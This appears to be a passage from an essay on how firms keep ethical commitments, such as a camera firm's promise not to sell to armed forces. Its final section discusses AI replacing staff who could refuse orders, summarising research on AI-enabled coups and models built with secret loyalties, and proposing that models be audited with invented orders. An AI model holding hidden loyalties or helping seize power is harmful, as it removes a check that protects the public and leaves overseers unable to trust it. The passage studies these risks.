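If these measures succeed, a firm may keep promises that it ought to revise. Suppose an army's mountain rescue unit wants the firm's cameras to find people buried by avalanches. The promise covers all armed forces, and employees chosen for their belief in it may refuse to discuss an exception that the founder would have welcomed. They would also be less likely to hear the case for an exception, since the firm has turned away the applicants who would have made it. Van den Steen argues that, from an outsider's point of view, firms may already invest too much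 in hiring people who agree.

One reply is that a firm's parts need to disagree with each other, even if the people within each part are fairly alike. A safety team has to look for reasons not to release a product, which is harder for people who share all the assumptions of those who built it. On this view, a developer should recruit safety staff who would be misfits elsewhere in the company, and accept that this will cause some friction.

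Mixed teams can suffer severe friction, as BancoSol's did, but they do not always fail. *How are Competing Logics Combined in Managerial Teams?* (Boone, Özcan and Li, 2022) studied new branches of Islamic banks in Turkey between 2002 and 2019, comparing uniform founding teams with teams that combined people from rival banking traditions. Branches with mixed teams grew faster than those with uniform teams if the leader came from the tradition that local customers regarded as legitimate, and more slowly if the leader came from the other, especially in ideologically divided communities.

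These results concern growth, which a safety team may slow by doing its job. But they suggest that a minority's effect depends on who is in charge, so an outsider can learn little from counting dissenters. The ASA cycle also makes misfits harder to keep. To resist it, a firm would have to let someone outside the product teams decide safety staff's pay and promotion.

### When AI systems do the work

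Every measure so far relies on a firm needing people to carry out its decisions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders who seize power have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader might replace them with systems loyal to one person, or somebody might build a secret loyalty into the systems that others would struggle to detect. They recommend, among other things, that developers train models not to help with coups and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties.

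Anthropic makes a similar argument in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate, and that replacing those people with AI might remove an important check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier or an employee might, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

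Both documents are about seizing power, which is far more serious than selling cameras, and neither measures how often refusals have stopped anyone. But their reasoning also applies to ordinary commitments. If obedient AI systems replaced the camera firm's clerk and engineer, only the technician could object. With believers at 27% of staff, the share of doubtful orders that reached at least one believer would fall from 61% to 27%.

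A model trained to refuse could replace some of that protection. But copies of one model are likely to make the same judgement, so a buyer who found a cover story that worked once could use it every time, whereas three people might each notice something different. A model also can't resign or write a farewell letter, so outsiders would lose the warning that departures sometimes give. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Anthropic thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has not prepared for it. A firm could also change a model's instructions in an afternoon, whereas it would need years to replace clerks who shared its values and had taken years to hire.

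A firm might nonetheless keep some promises better with AI systems than with people. A model earns no commission and doesn't get tired of phoning buyers. The firm could also test it by sending it a thousand invented orders, some from armies posing as other buyers, and counting how many it approved. An auditor could repeat the test after every update if the firm allowed it.
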